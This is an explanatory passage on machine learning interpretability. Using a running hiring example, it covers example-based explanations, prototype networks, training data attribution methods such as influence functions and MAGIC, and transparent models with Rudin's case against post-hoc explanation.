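The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Aron is Nora's nearest neighbour if the distance covers only tenure and test result, but Mira is nearest if it also includes the break. Aron's case might make Nora feel unfairly treated, since he did no better on the test and got the job, while Mira's case makes the rejection look routine. The formula and Nora's score are the same either way, so a company can influence Nora's impression of the decision through its choice of distance measure.

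Even with the break left out, whether Aron or Mira is closer to Nora depends on the units. With tenure in months, Aron is 12 away from Nora and Mira is still 2 away. Multiplying each difference by the feature's weight in the formula seems the best choice for explaining this formula. Aron's extra year and Mira's two missing test points then each count as 2, so they tie.

Some models decide by looking up similar cases. Suppose the company predicted Nora's rating by averaging the ratings of the two past employees nearest to her, B and C, who are both at a distance of 2 and have ratings of 8 and 18. The average is 13, which is below 14, so the company would still reject her. B and C would be the reason for that score, whereas Aron and Mira had no part in the score Nora got from the company's actual model. A record's similarity to Nora's also doesn't show that it influenced the formula, and finding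 that out takes a separate calculation.

### What a comparison can establish

Similar cases are good evidence of whether a company treats people consistently. If Nora found that the company had hired someone with the same tenure and test result as hers, she would know that something besides the formula had affected one of the decisions.

Similar cases are weaker evidence of which difference mattered. Aron has a longer tenure than Nora and no career break, so comparing them does not show that only tenure counted. The three decisions fit at least three rules: hire people with 14 points, hire people with three years of tenure, or hire people without a career break.

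More cases can rule some of these out. An applicant with four years of tenure, a test result of 6 and a one-year break scores 14 points and gets the job, so a break doesn't disqualify people. Another with three years and a test result of 6 scores 12 points and is rejected, so three years aren't always enough. But other formulas would still fit all five decisions, and the nearest cases don't necessarily distinguish between them.

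### Prototypes and criticisms

An analyst can also choose a few cases that represent everybody, rather than cases near one person. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that typical cases, or prototypes, rarely give an adequate picture of complicated data. Their method, MMD-critic, adds criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

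MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of cases differ. It uses a similarity function k, which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average k(case, case) − 2 × average k(case, prototype) + average k(prototype, prototype)

The first term doesn't depend on the choice of prototypes. Making MMD² as small as possible therefore means making this as large as possible:

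J = 2 × average k(case, prototype) − average k(prototype, prototype)

The first part of J raises its value when the prototypes resemble many cases, and the second lowers it when they resemble one another. Trying every set would take too long, so the computer adds one prototype at a time, always the one that raises J most. Under certain conditions on k, this method reaches at least 63% of the highest possible J.

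To find the criticisms, the computer then calculates for each remaining case x

f(x) = average k(x, case) − average k(x, prototype)

The prototypes underrepresent cases like x when f(x) is far above zero and overrepresent them when it is far below zero. The criticisms are the cases where f(x) is furthest from zero. An extra term favours criticisms that differ from one another.

Nora, Aron and Mira are enough to illustrate this, with k = exp(−distance²/4). When distance is measured on tenure and test result, J is 0.43 for Nora, 0.38 for Aron and 0.10 for Mira, so Nora is the best single prototype. With Nora as the prototype, f is 0.18 for Mira and −0.09 for Aron, so Mira is the criticism. If the distance also includes the break, Nora is still the prototype, but f is 0.10 for Mira and 0.29 for Aron, so Aron becomes the criticism.

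The criticisms for photographs of two dog breeds included a black-and-white picture and pictures of dogs in costumes. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applied the method to a standard set of small photographs, and the criticisms for aeroplanes included many pictures with a white background. Most aeroplanes in the set are in the sky, so a model trained on it might rely on the sky.

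That is only a suspicion, because MMD-critic describes the data and needs no model. In a pilot study, people sorted animal pictures into groups with 88% accuracy when they saw prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with random examples. The study had only four participants, a weakness that Jitkrittum (2017) raised in slides about the paper.

An analyst can use the model to find similar cases by running them through part of a neural network and measuring distances between the resulting lists of numbers. The software library Xplique, from the research programme DEEL, offers this option. The examples then depend on how the network represents the cases, so they may not seem similar to a person.

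### Networks that classify by similarity

In a prototype network, similarity produces the decision itself. The best-known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained to tell apart 200 species of birds. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each described by a list of numbers.
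2. ProtoPNet compares every cell with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. Each prototype is a list of numbers of the same length.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the similarity to the best-matching cell.
4. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

If d is the distance between a cell and a prototype, their similarity is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

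where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite when d is zero.

Training rewards the network for giving correct answers, for placing a cell of each photograph close to some prototype of its own species, and for keeping the photograph's cells far from the prototypes of other species. The computer then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species, so people can see the prototype as a piece of a real picture.

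ProtoPNet matched the head of a red-bellied woodpecker in a photograph to a prototypical head with a similarity score of 6.5, and its wing to a prototypical wing with a score of 4.4. ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same image networks without prototypes, and two of its six versions were more accurate.

Zhong treats looking up one of the model's prototypes as reading the model, not as post-hoc analysis. That is right for the similarities and weights, which determine the score. But the person receiving the explanation compares two pieces of a picture rather than the lists of numbers that the network compares.

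### Similar to the network, similar to people

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network rates two pieces of an image as similar exactly when people do. They found cases where the network rated pieces as similar but people would not, and cases where the reverse was true.

In one experiment, researchers added noise to bird photographs to make a prototype match the wrong part of the bird. The noise changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which people can't see. In one example, the network matched a prototype of a head to the bird's stomach. The researchers tested 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. The noise moved at least one match in 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93% with another. Training the networks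 to resist such noise cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Nobody is likely to add such noise by accident. The other experiment is more worrying because it used JPEG compression, which is very common. The researchers heavily compressed all the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if a data set came from several sources. Three networks trained on these photographs were 80–82% accurate on test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 45–50% accurate on the originals. They had learned to use traces of compression that people barely notice. The explanations still showed pieces of birds and didn't indicate that compression mattered. Compressing random training photographs of every species raised accuracy on the originals to 76–78% and made the similarities more stable, but didn't fully solve the problem.

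Prototypes can reveal that a network relies on a misleading clue, if people can see the clue. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on prototype networks, gives an example from skin cancer detection. Only pictures of benign lesions contained coloured patches, and one of the network's prototypes for benign lesions was a coloured patch.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a series of studies with nearly 1,000 participants, asked people to rate how similar the matched pieces looked. For ProtoTree, which applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests for prototypes, the correlation between people's ratings and the network's similarities was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, but neither was statistically significant. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people are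 unreliable at putting fine-grained numbers on vague concepts, and that the study hid the network's similarity values from them. These objections make the low correlations less convincing, but they don't affect the experiments with noise and compression, which needed no ratings.

### How many prototypes a decision needs

Even if the network's measure of similarity matched people's judgments, a short list of prototypes could mislead them. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two species of penguin and five prototypes.

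| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, first picture | Similarity, second picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

An explanation that shows only the best match can be the same for two pictures that the network classifies differently. The first picture scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as a royal penguin. The second scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as an emperor penguin. The best match for both pictures is "royal beak", with the same similarity.

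Soria and colleagues calculated how many of the best matches an explanation must include to guarantee that any other picture with those matches would get the same answer. ProtoPNet's explanations typically show about ten. Handwritten digits needed 9 on average, car models 25, breeds of cats and dogs 78, and bird species 239. Wrong answers usually needed more than correct ones. The guarantee covers every possible combination of the remaining similarities, including some that may never occur in real pictures, so ten prototypes may be more informative than these figures suggest, but they still don't prove why the network chose one species over another. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends the calculation to newer types of prototype network.

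### Prototype networks since 2025

A match between two pieces of a picture doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture made them similar. Elhadri and colleagues consider this a central problem, and add that retraining the same network can produce different prototypes. One network they describe, LucidPPN, separates colour from shape and texture. However, *OPAL* (2026) points out that LucidPPN needs another model to find the parts of the object first.

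Other researchers try to improve the prototypes. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, found that a species' prototypes often show the same part. They form prototypes by clustering the outputs of large pretrained image models, so that each covers a different part. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users pick out prototypes that mix several concepts, and the system splits them. On drawings of artificial birds, for example, it split one prototype into one for a red wing with a leg and another for a leg alone.

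Another approach changes how the network measures or reports similarity. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) uses a psychological theory in which similarity depends on the features that two things share and those that only one of them has. A comparison of Nora with Aron would then list their equal test results separately from their different tenures and breaks. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) converts similarity scores between images of the digestive tract into words ranging from "low" to "high". The words are easier to read than the numbers, but they reveal no more about what two images have in common.

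*Engram Memory Network* (2026) chooses prototypes that look more like the input, scoring 17% better on average than the best earlier network on two automatic measures of visual similarity. The paper acknowledges that human judgments would be a better test. Greater visual similarity also can't solve the compression problem, because the pictures in that case already looked alike to people and the network was responding to something else. *Birds look like cars* (2025) shows that bird classifiers can use pictures of cars as prototypes and, except in the smallest model, lose little accuracy.

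Elhadri and colleagues suggest two ways to find out what a match is based on. A language model that can process images could describe what the two pieces have in common, but its description might be unrelated to why the prototype network matched them. The more reliable way is to change one property of the input, such as its colour, and check whether the prototype still matches. Nora can do the same with Aron's case by entering his break and his tenure one at a time, which shows that only the tenure changes her score.

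## Tracing a decision to training data

The records of the four past employees affected Nora's score, unlike Aron's and Mira's cases. Training data attribution measures how much individual training records changed a model's output. It usually starts from a counterfactual question, such as what Nora would have scored if the company had left B's record out of the training data.

### Leaving out one record

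Leave-one-out retraining directly measures how a training record affected a decision. The analyst removes the record, retrains the model in the same way and compares the outputs. For the company, this takes four small calculations.

| Record left out | New formula | Nora's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × tenure + test − 6 | 10 | Rejected |
| B | test + 10 | 18 | Hired |
| C | 2 × tenure − test + 10 | 6 | Rejected |
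| D | 2 × tenure + 3 × test − 14 | 14 | Hired |

B had the shortest tenure and the lowest rating. Without B, the remaining records show no sign that tenure matters. A had six years of tenure and a rating of 16, while C and D had four years and also averaged 16, with the same average test score as A. The formula therefore no longer includes tenure, and Nora gets the job by four points.

A model with a million training records would need a million retrainings, so researchers look for ways to estimate the result.

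### Influence functions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a shortcut from statistics into machine learning. To estimate the effect of removing a record z, the analyst works out what would happen if z counted slightly less, by a fraction ε, and extrapolates from that.

1. Training has made the total loss (here the sum of squared errors) as small as possible, so the gradients of the individual records' losses cancel out. If z counts less, they no longer do. The imbalance is ε × ∇ℓ(z), where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of z's loss with respect to the model's weights.
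2. The weights have to move until the gradients cancel again. The Hessian H, a table of the second derivatives of the total loss, shows how fast the total gradient changes as the weights move. The required move is about ε × H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.
3. Removing the record completely means setting ε to 1. This assumes that the effect grows in a straight line all the way.

The estimated change in the output for a person x is then

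∇f(x) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of that person's output with respect to the weights.

The calculation for B is easiest if the formula measures everyone from the average employee, who has four years of tenure and a test score of 6:

score = 14 + 2 × (tenure − 4) + 1 × (test − 6)

B is two years below average on tenure and exactly average on the test. The formula gives B 10 points, two more than the manager did. In this form the Hessian has only three nonzero entries, one for each number in the formula, so inverting it just means dividing by them.

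| | Constant | Tenure weight | Test weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of B's squared error | 4 | −8 | 0 |
| Entry in the Hessian | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Estimated change without B | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Actual change without B | +2 | −2 | 0 |

Nora is two years below average on tenure and two points above average on the test. With the estimated changes, she scores 14.5 − 2 × 1.5 + 2 = 13.5. The influence function therefore predicts that her score will rise by only 1.5 points and that she will be rejected again, but when the model is retrained, she scores 18 and gets the job.

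The estimate is too small because it uses the Hessian of all four records, including B's own contribution. When B's record goes, that contribution goes too, and less holds the formula in place. Leverage measures how large the contribution is:

h = 1/4 + (−2)²/8 + 0²/8 = 0.75

If the manager had rated B one point higher, the formula's score for B would have risen by 0.75. For least squares, dividing the estimate by 1 − h gives the exact change:

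1.5 / (1 − 0.75) = 6

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) extends this correction to other models and to groups of records. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested it on five tasks with images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training records. The ordinary estimates were usually too small, while the corrected ones were close to the results of retraining.

The records' leverages add up to the number of fitted quantities. Here that number is three, so the four records average 0.75 each. With 4,000 records the average would be 0.00075, and the correction would rarely matter. The company's example has unusually few records for a simple formula, but many modern models have more weights than training records.

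Because all four employees have the same leverage, the estimates rank them correctly and are each a quarter of the true size. They are good enough to find the records that matter most, but not to tell whether the decision would have changed, which they get wrong for D as well as for B.

The figure of 13.5 is instead the exact score Nora would have received if the manager had given B a rating of 10, as the formula predicted, rather than 8.

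### Influence and resemblance

B and C are equally close to Nora, but leaving out B raises her score by six points and leaving out C lowers it by six.

Koh and Liang's formula explains the difference. A record that the model predicts badly has a larger gradient, so it affects the model more, and the direction of the effect depends on whether the prediction was too high or too low. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the other records limit that effect. In a program that told handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found a training image of a 7 that made the program less confident that another 7 was a 7.

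### A different question in deep networks

Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched retraining for a simple model of handwritten digits. Neural networks are harder, and Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why. For each of several networks, they removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated change in test loss with three other calculations. These are the correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits:

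| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished weights | Modified objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty removals are too few to estimate the weaker correlations precisely, but the contrast with the last column is clear. Bae and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch with retraining to three differences in what the calculations measure.

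The result of retraining a large network depends on its starting point, because many different weights can fit the data equally well. The company would have this problem if it lost both B and D. "Test + 10" and "2 × tenure + 3 × test − 14" both fit A and C perfectly, but one gives Nora 18 points and the other 14.

Another is damping. The Hessian of a neural network often has no usable inverse, so analysts add a small constant λ to each entry on its diagonal. This has the same effect as penalising changes to the weights from their current values.

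The third is that developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Retraining for longer improves the fit to the other records, and would do so even if no record had been left out.

The modified objective, called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), takes these differences into account. It looks for the weights that minimise

average change in the model's training outputs − ε × loss on z + (λ/2) × squared change in the weights

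The first term uses the Bregman divergence, a measure of distance that depends on the loss function. In effect, the PBRF measures how the finished model would change if it had to get worse at z while otherwise staying much the same. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate this change accurately, and that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled records. It is less useful to Nora, who wants to know whether the company would have hired her if its model had been trained on different records.

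### Data Shapley values

Even when retraining is practical, leave-one-out can understate the influence of duplicated records. Suppose the company had accidentally entered B's record twice, giving Nora a score of 11.1. Removing one copy would raise her score by only 0.9 points, while removing both would raise it by 6.9.

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) therefore applies Shapley's formula to training records. The records replace the features, and v(S) becomes the performance of a model trained on the set S. Performance can be measured by accuracy on a whole test set or by the loss on a single case. Identical records always get equal values.

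The exact calculation needs a trained model for every possible set of records. Ghorbani and Zou approximate it by adding records in randomly sampled orders and stopping once further records barely improve the model. They used this method to look for mislabelled examples in three data sets, checking the records with the lowest values first. It found the errors faster than leave-one-out did. On two of the three models, leave-one-out did no better than checking records at random.

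Training data can also have a negative value. When Ghorbani and Zou used records from 22 British health centres to predict colon cancer, the Nottingham centre's data made predictions worse. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham, patients who developed the disease did not differ significantly in age from those who didn't.

### Gradient tracing, TRAK and MAGIC

Several methods avoid both mass retraining and the full Hessian. In a survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe TracIn, which follows the model through training. Each step on a record z moves the weights against the gradient of z's loss. If the gradient of the test case's loss points the same way, the step lowers that loss too. TracIn adds up these effects at saved checkpoints:

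sum over checkpoints of learning rate × ∇ℓ(test case) · ∇ℓ(z)

The learning rate sets the size of each step. TracIn takes little compute, but because it ignores the Hessian, it can get the direction of a training example's effect wrong. When applied to the company's original formula, with the finished weights as the only checkpoint, TracIn implies that leaving out A would raise Nora's score, but leaving out A actually lowers it to 10. Tenure and test scores are all positive, so every employee's gradient either lines up with Nora's or opposes it, depending only on whether the formula scored that employee too high or too low. Koh and Liang saw the same mistake with images, whose pixel values are never negative.

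An approximation called EK-FAC keeps the Hessian but breaks it into small pieces, layer by layer. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the basic version stores two million numbers instead of a trillion. TRAK instead treats the trained network as if it were linear in its weights, compresses the gradients by random projection, and averages the results over a few trained models.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence function exactly. The method goes back through every training step and calculates how the final output would have changed if a record had counted slightly less at that step. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random sets of 1% of the training data, retraining, and comparing the predicted and actual losses. On small photographs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.96 for MAGIC and about 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language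 model trained to follow instructions, it was 0.97 for MAGIC, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

MAGIC is this successful partly because it addresses a narrower question. Training usually involves chance, such as random starting weights and a random order of examples, so retraining on the same data gives a slightly different model each time. Ilyas and Engstrom hold these random choices fixed and ask how one specific model would have turned out with different training data. That seems to be the right question for someone whom the model has rejected.

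An exact influence function is still an extrapolation, and its accuracy falls as the analyst removes more data. In the company's case, it would again predict 13.5, because B makes up a quarter of the records. MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, so the analyst may have to adjust the procedure.

| Method | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One training run per record |
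| Data Shapley | One training run per set of records, or a sample of sets |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | Gradients for every record and an approximate Hessian |
| TracIn | Gradients for every record at each checkpoint |
| TRAK | Gradients for every record in each of several trained models |
| MAGIC | About 3–5 training runs per output explained |

For a single output, MAGIC was much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC in the photograph experiment. But explaining 1,000 rejections with MAGIC would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC can reuse most of their computation from one output to the next. A follow-up paper, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), presents a method intended to handle many outputs at once.

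### Language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC to large language models and interpreted the results as approximations of the PBRF. Such results are difficult to check because retraining takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of processor time for retraining to validate its attributions.

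In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of influence functions on small language models. They removed every training sentence they could find that had a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact, then trained a second model on the rest. For the test sentences that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences. To focus on the pattern or fact itself, they ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced a correct test sentence than an incorrect one.

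| What the model had learned | Share of the ten most influential sentences that contained it, best method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions; words such as "anymore" | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% |

A simple search for matching words scored 100% on "himself" and "herself", far better than any influence function, but it did worse on facts.

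The low scores for facts may not all reflect errors by the methods. For a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", a sentence counted as correct only if it named both Paris and France. With one of the methods, only 19% of the most influential Wikipedia sentences named both, and 66% named just one. Sentences that name just one may still influence the answer, since a model trained on many sentences about Paris is more likely to answer "Paris". Consistent with this, removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on well-documented facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

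Some other results look like side effects of the method. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to putting all gradients on the same scale, which gives very short texts more weight.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from a text the model has generated. They train the model slightly towards that text, and slightly away from it, and see which training texts' losses change most. This requires no retraining from scratch, but it measures how the finished model would change rather than how its original training shaped it.

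### Influence and matching text

The simplest way to link a language model's output to its training data is to search the data for identical passages, as the tool OLMoTrace does. A match proves that the passage was in the training data, which is useful in a dispute about copying. But the model might have written the same words without that passage, since many other texts could have led to them.

Training texts can also influence an output they share no words with. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model translating a short English text about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The influential training texts included examples of the same task on an unrelated subject: English sentences about a singer's career, each followed by a Chinese translation.

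*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) measures how far 12 such methods agree on 35 fine-tuned language models. Some methods used gradients, while others compared the model's internal states, text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same type. It never exceeded 65% between different types, except between embeddings and shared words.

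A ranking of influential documents therefore means little without the name of the method that produced it. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people could pick whichever method supports their preferred claim about whose data mattered.

### Groups of records and what a model learned

A single record seldom has much effect on a large model, because many others contain similar information. A leave-one-out effect close to zero may only mean that the record has near-duplicates. Testing the effect of removing a group of records helps, but the analyst has to choose the group. Adding up the estimates for single records to predict the group's effect becomes less reliable as the group grows. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, the error from assuming a linear effect rose sharply as they removed more data.

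Even an exact figure for one record's effect isn't enough to work out what the model learned from it. Leaving out B raises Nora's score by six points, but one has to compare the two formulas to see that including B's record made the formula reward tenure. Nobody can read two versions of a large language model in the same way.

Koh and Liang's method can also estimate the effect of altering a record, which can be more informative than deleting it. Each extra point in the manager's rating of B would have raised Nora's score by 0.75, so B would have needed a rating of about 10.7 instead of 8 for the company to hire Nora.

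## Transparent models and logical proofs

Anyone who reads the company's formula can see that a year of tenure is worth two test points and that a career break has no effect. Explanations of this kind come from the trained model itself. Either a person reads the model, or a computer proves something about it.

### Models that people can read

The company's formula resembles a scoring system, which adds up small whole-number points for a few features. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. If neither has earlier arrests, a 45-year-old gets −1 point, which means a risk of 11.9%, and a 20-year-old gets 1 point, which means a risk of 50%.

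A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. In a decision tree, the answer to each question determines the next question, so the reader only has to follow one path.

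An additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature:

score = f₁(tenure) + f₂(test)

The curves can bend, for example if the company ignores tenure beyond five years, and a reader can still look at one feature at a time. Developers often add terms for pairs of features to improve accuracy. However, Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that popular methods learn such irregular shapes for these pairs that nobody can interpret them or check them against expert knowledge. Koike's model, which allows only simple shapes, was about as accurate as standard additive models on six data sets.

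### Finding the best simple model

The usual way to build a tree is to choose the best question at each step without looking ahead. Rudin warns that this can produce 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. The alternative is to search for the best model overall, by making this sum as small as possible:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases.

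Suppose the company only wants to predict whether an employee's rating will reach 14. The single rule "at least three years of tenure" correctly classifies all four past employees, so its sum is 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. The company's formula misclassifies D and has two terms, so its sum is 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27. Four records are too few to show which would do better on new applicants.

Larger problems have too many possible models to try each one. A method called branch and bound eliminates many at once. If the first few rules in a list already make more errors than the best complete list found so far, the computer can discard every list that starts with them. CORELS, the program that produced Rudin's rule list, found the best possible list for its data in under a minute.

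Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of cases but only a small number of features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially as features are added. Several studies in their survey found that optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new cases than trees built step by step.

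### Rudin's argument for transparent models

Rudin wants organisations to use transparent models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complicated models afterwards. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, yet a list of three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida.

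Complicated inputs also lead to mistakes. If people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain an error. The COMPAS score doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to do so themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They would notice the omission if they could read the formula.

Rudin adds that COMPAS would probably be transparent if its owner published it. A simple model isn't enough to make a decision transparent, because Nora can't read even a one-line formula if the company keeps it secret.

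Transparent models usually take more expertise and computation to build, but Rudin considers the effort worthwhile when errors have serious consequences. Rudin also disputes that transparent models must be less accurate, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on the same data. The researchers gained more from interpreting the results and correcting problems in the data than from changing algorithms.

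### Many models of similar accuracy

Theoretical support for this view comes from the Rashomon set, all the models of a given type whose error is close to the lowest achievable. The statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

The company's formula has a squared error of 16. If the company accepted anything up to 20, the Rashomon set would include

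score = 1.5 × tenure + 1.5 × test − 1

This formula gives a year of tenure and a test point equal weight. It makes the same decisions as the original about all four past employees, but it gives Nora 14 points, so she gets the job.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, a large Rashomon set (the set of good models) contains simple models, because simple functions can approximate complicated ones. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that noise in the world makes many models about equally good. That should apply to hiring, since managers' ratings are noisy.

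The size of the set is hard to measure, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb. If very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data, the set is probably large. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that accuracy and interpretability don't conflict "in many domains".

### Evidence on the cost in accuracy

Recent results show that the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the best complicated model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for an additive model. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. The network was more accurate than standard interpretable models on nearly all the data sets tested, and it matched the complicated models on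 some data sets and fell slightly behind them on others. It therefore recovered most of the accuracy that the standard interpretable models lost.

According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but combinations of many decision trees generally outperform neural networks on such data. Vidal and Ferry say that single decision trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks.

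Rudin proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate transparent model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate transparent alternatives are. The weaker version seems easier to defend because it doesn't assume that transparent models are, or aren't, as accurate. It would show how much accuracy, if any, a transparent model loses on the data in question, which results from other data sets can't show.

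### Simple models that imitate complicated ones

If a company has already chosen a complicated model, an analyst can fit a simple one to its outputs. LIME does this around one case, while a global surrogate imitates the model on all inputs. The analyst makes this sum as small as possible:

disagreement with the complicated model + λ × size of the surrogate

The first term measures fidelity, or how closely the surrogate matches the model rather than the real outcomes. In *Function Trees* (2024), the surrogate's root mean squared error was 0.053 for a random forest and 0.13 for boosted trees, which are trained one after another to correct earlier errors. Without such a figure, a reader can't tell whether the surrogate describes the model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* describes a programming mistake that reversed the direction of every LIME explanation. Their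 fidelity became negative, meaning they predicted the model's outputs worse than always predicting the average would.

Rudin objects that a surrogate with 90% agreement is wrong about a tenth of cases, and the people concerned can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Even perfect agreement on the cases tested doesn't show that the surrogate uses the same features. Among the company's applicants, the average score falls by one point for each year of career break, so someone could fit the surrogate

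score = 15 − break

This gives Nora 12 points, her real score. It also gives the right decisions for Aron, who has no break, and Mira, who has a three-year break. But the company's formula doesn't use the break.

Rudin accuses the news organisation ProPublica of a similar mistake. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes a possible check called "internal fidelity", which compares the surrogate's feature attributions with those of the original model. This check would reveal the problem with the surrogate based on breaks if the analyst used marginal Shapley values,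 which assign the break zero attribution in the company's formula.

Some surrogates match the original on every possible input. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm, "born-again trees", that turns a random forest into the smallest single tree that always gives the same answer. Even checking whether one tree is equivalent to a forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The smallest tree can also be hard to read. A tree could need eight branches, each with its own minimum test score, to reproduce the company's one-line formula for whole years of tenure.

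### Proving which facts are enough

A logical proof can be exact about one decision without replacing the whole model. An abductive explanation, also called a sufficient reason, is a set of features whose values guarantee the output whatever the other features are. In symbols, for a case v that the model f puts in class c, a set S is sufficient if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = c

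The set must also be minimal, meaning that it stops being sufficient if any feature is removed.

Nora's two years of tenure and test score of 8 together guarantee her rejection, regardless of her career break. Neither fact alone guarantees it. Eight years of tenure would be enough to guarantee her the job.

A case can have several such explanations. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) gives the example of a model that returns 1 unless both inputs are zero or less. If the inputs are 3 and 2, either value alone guarantees an output of 1, so each is an explanation.

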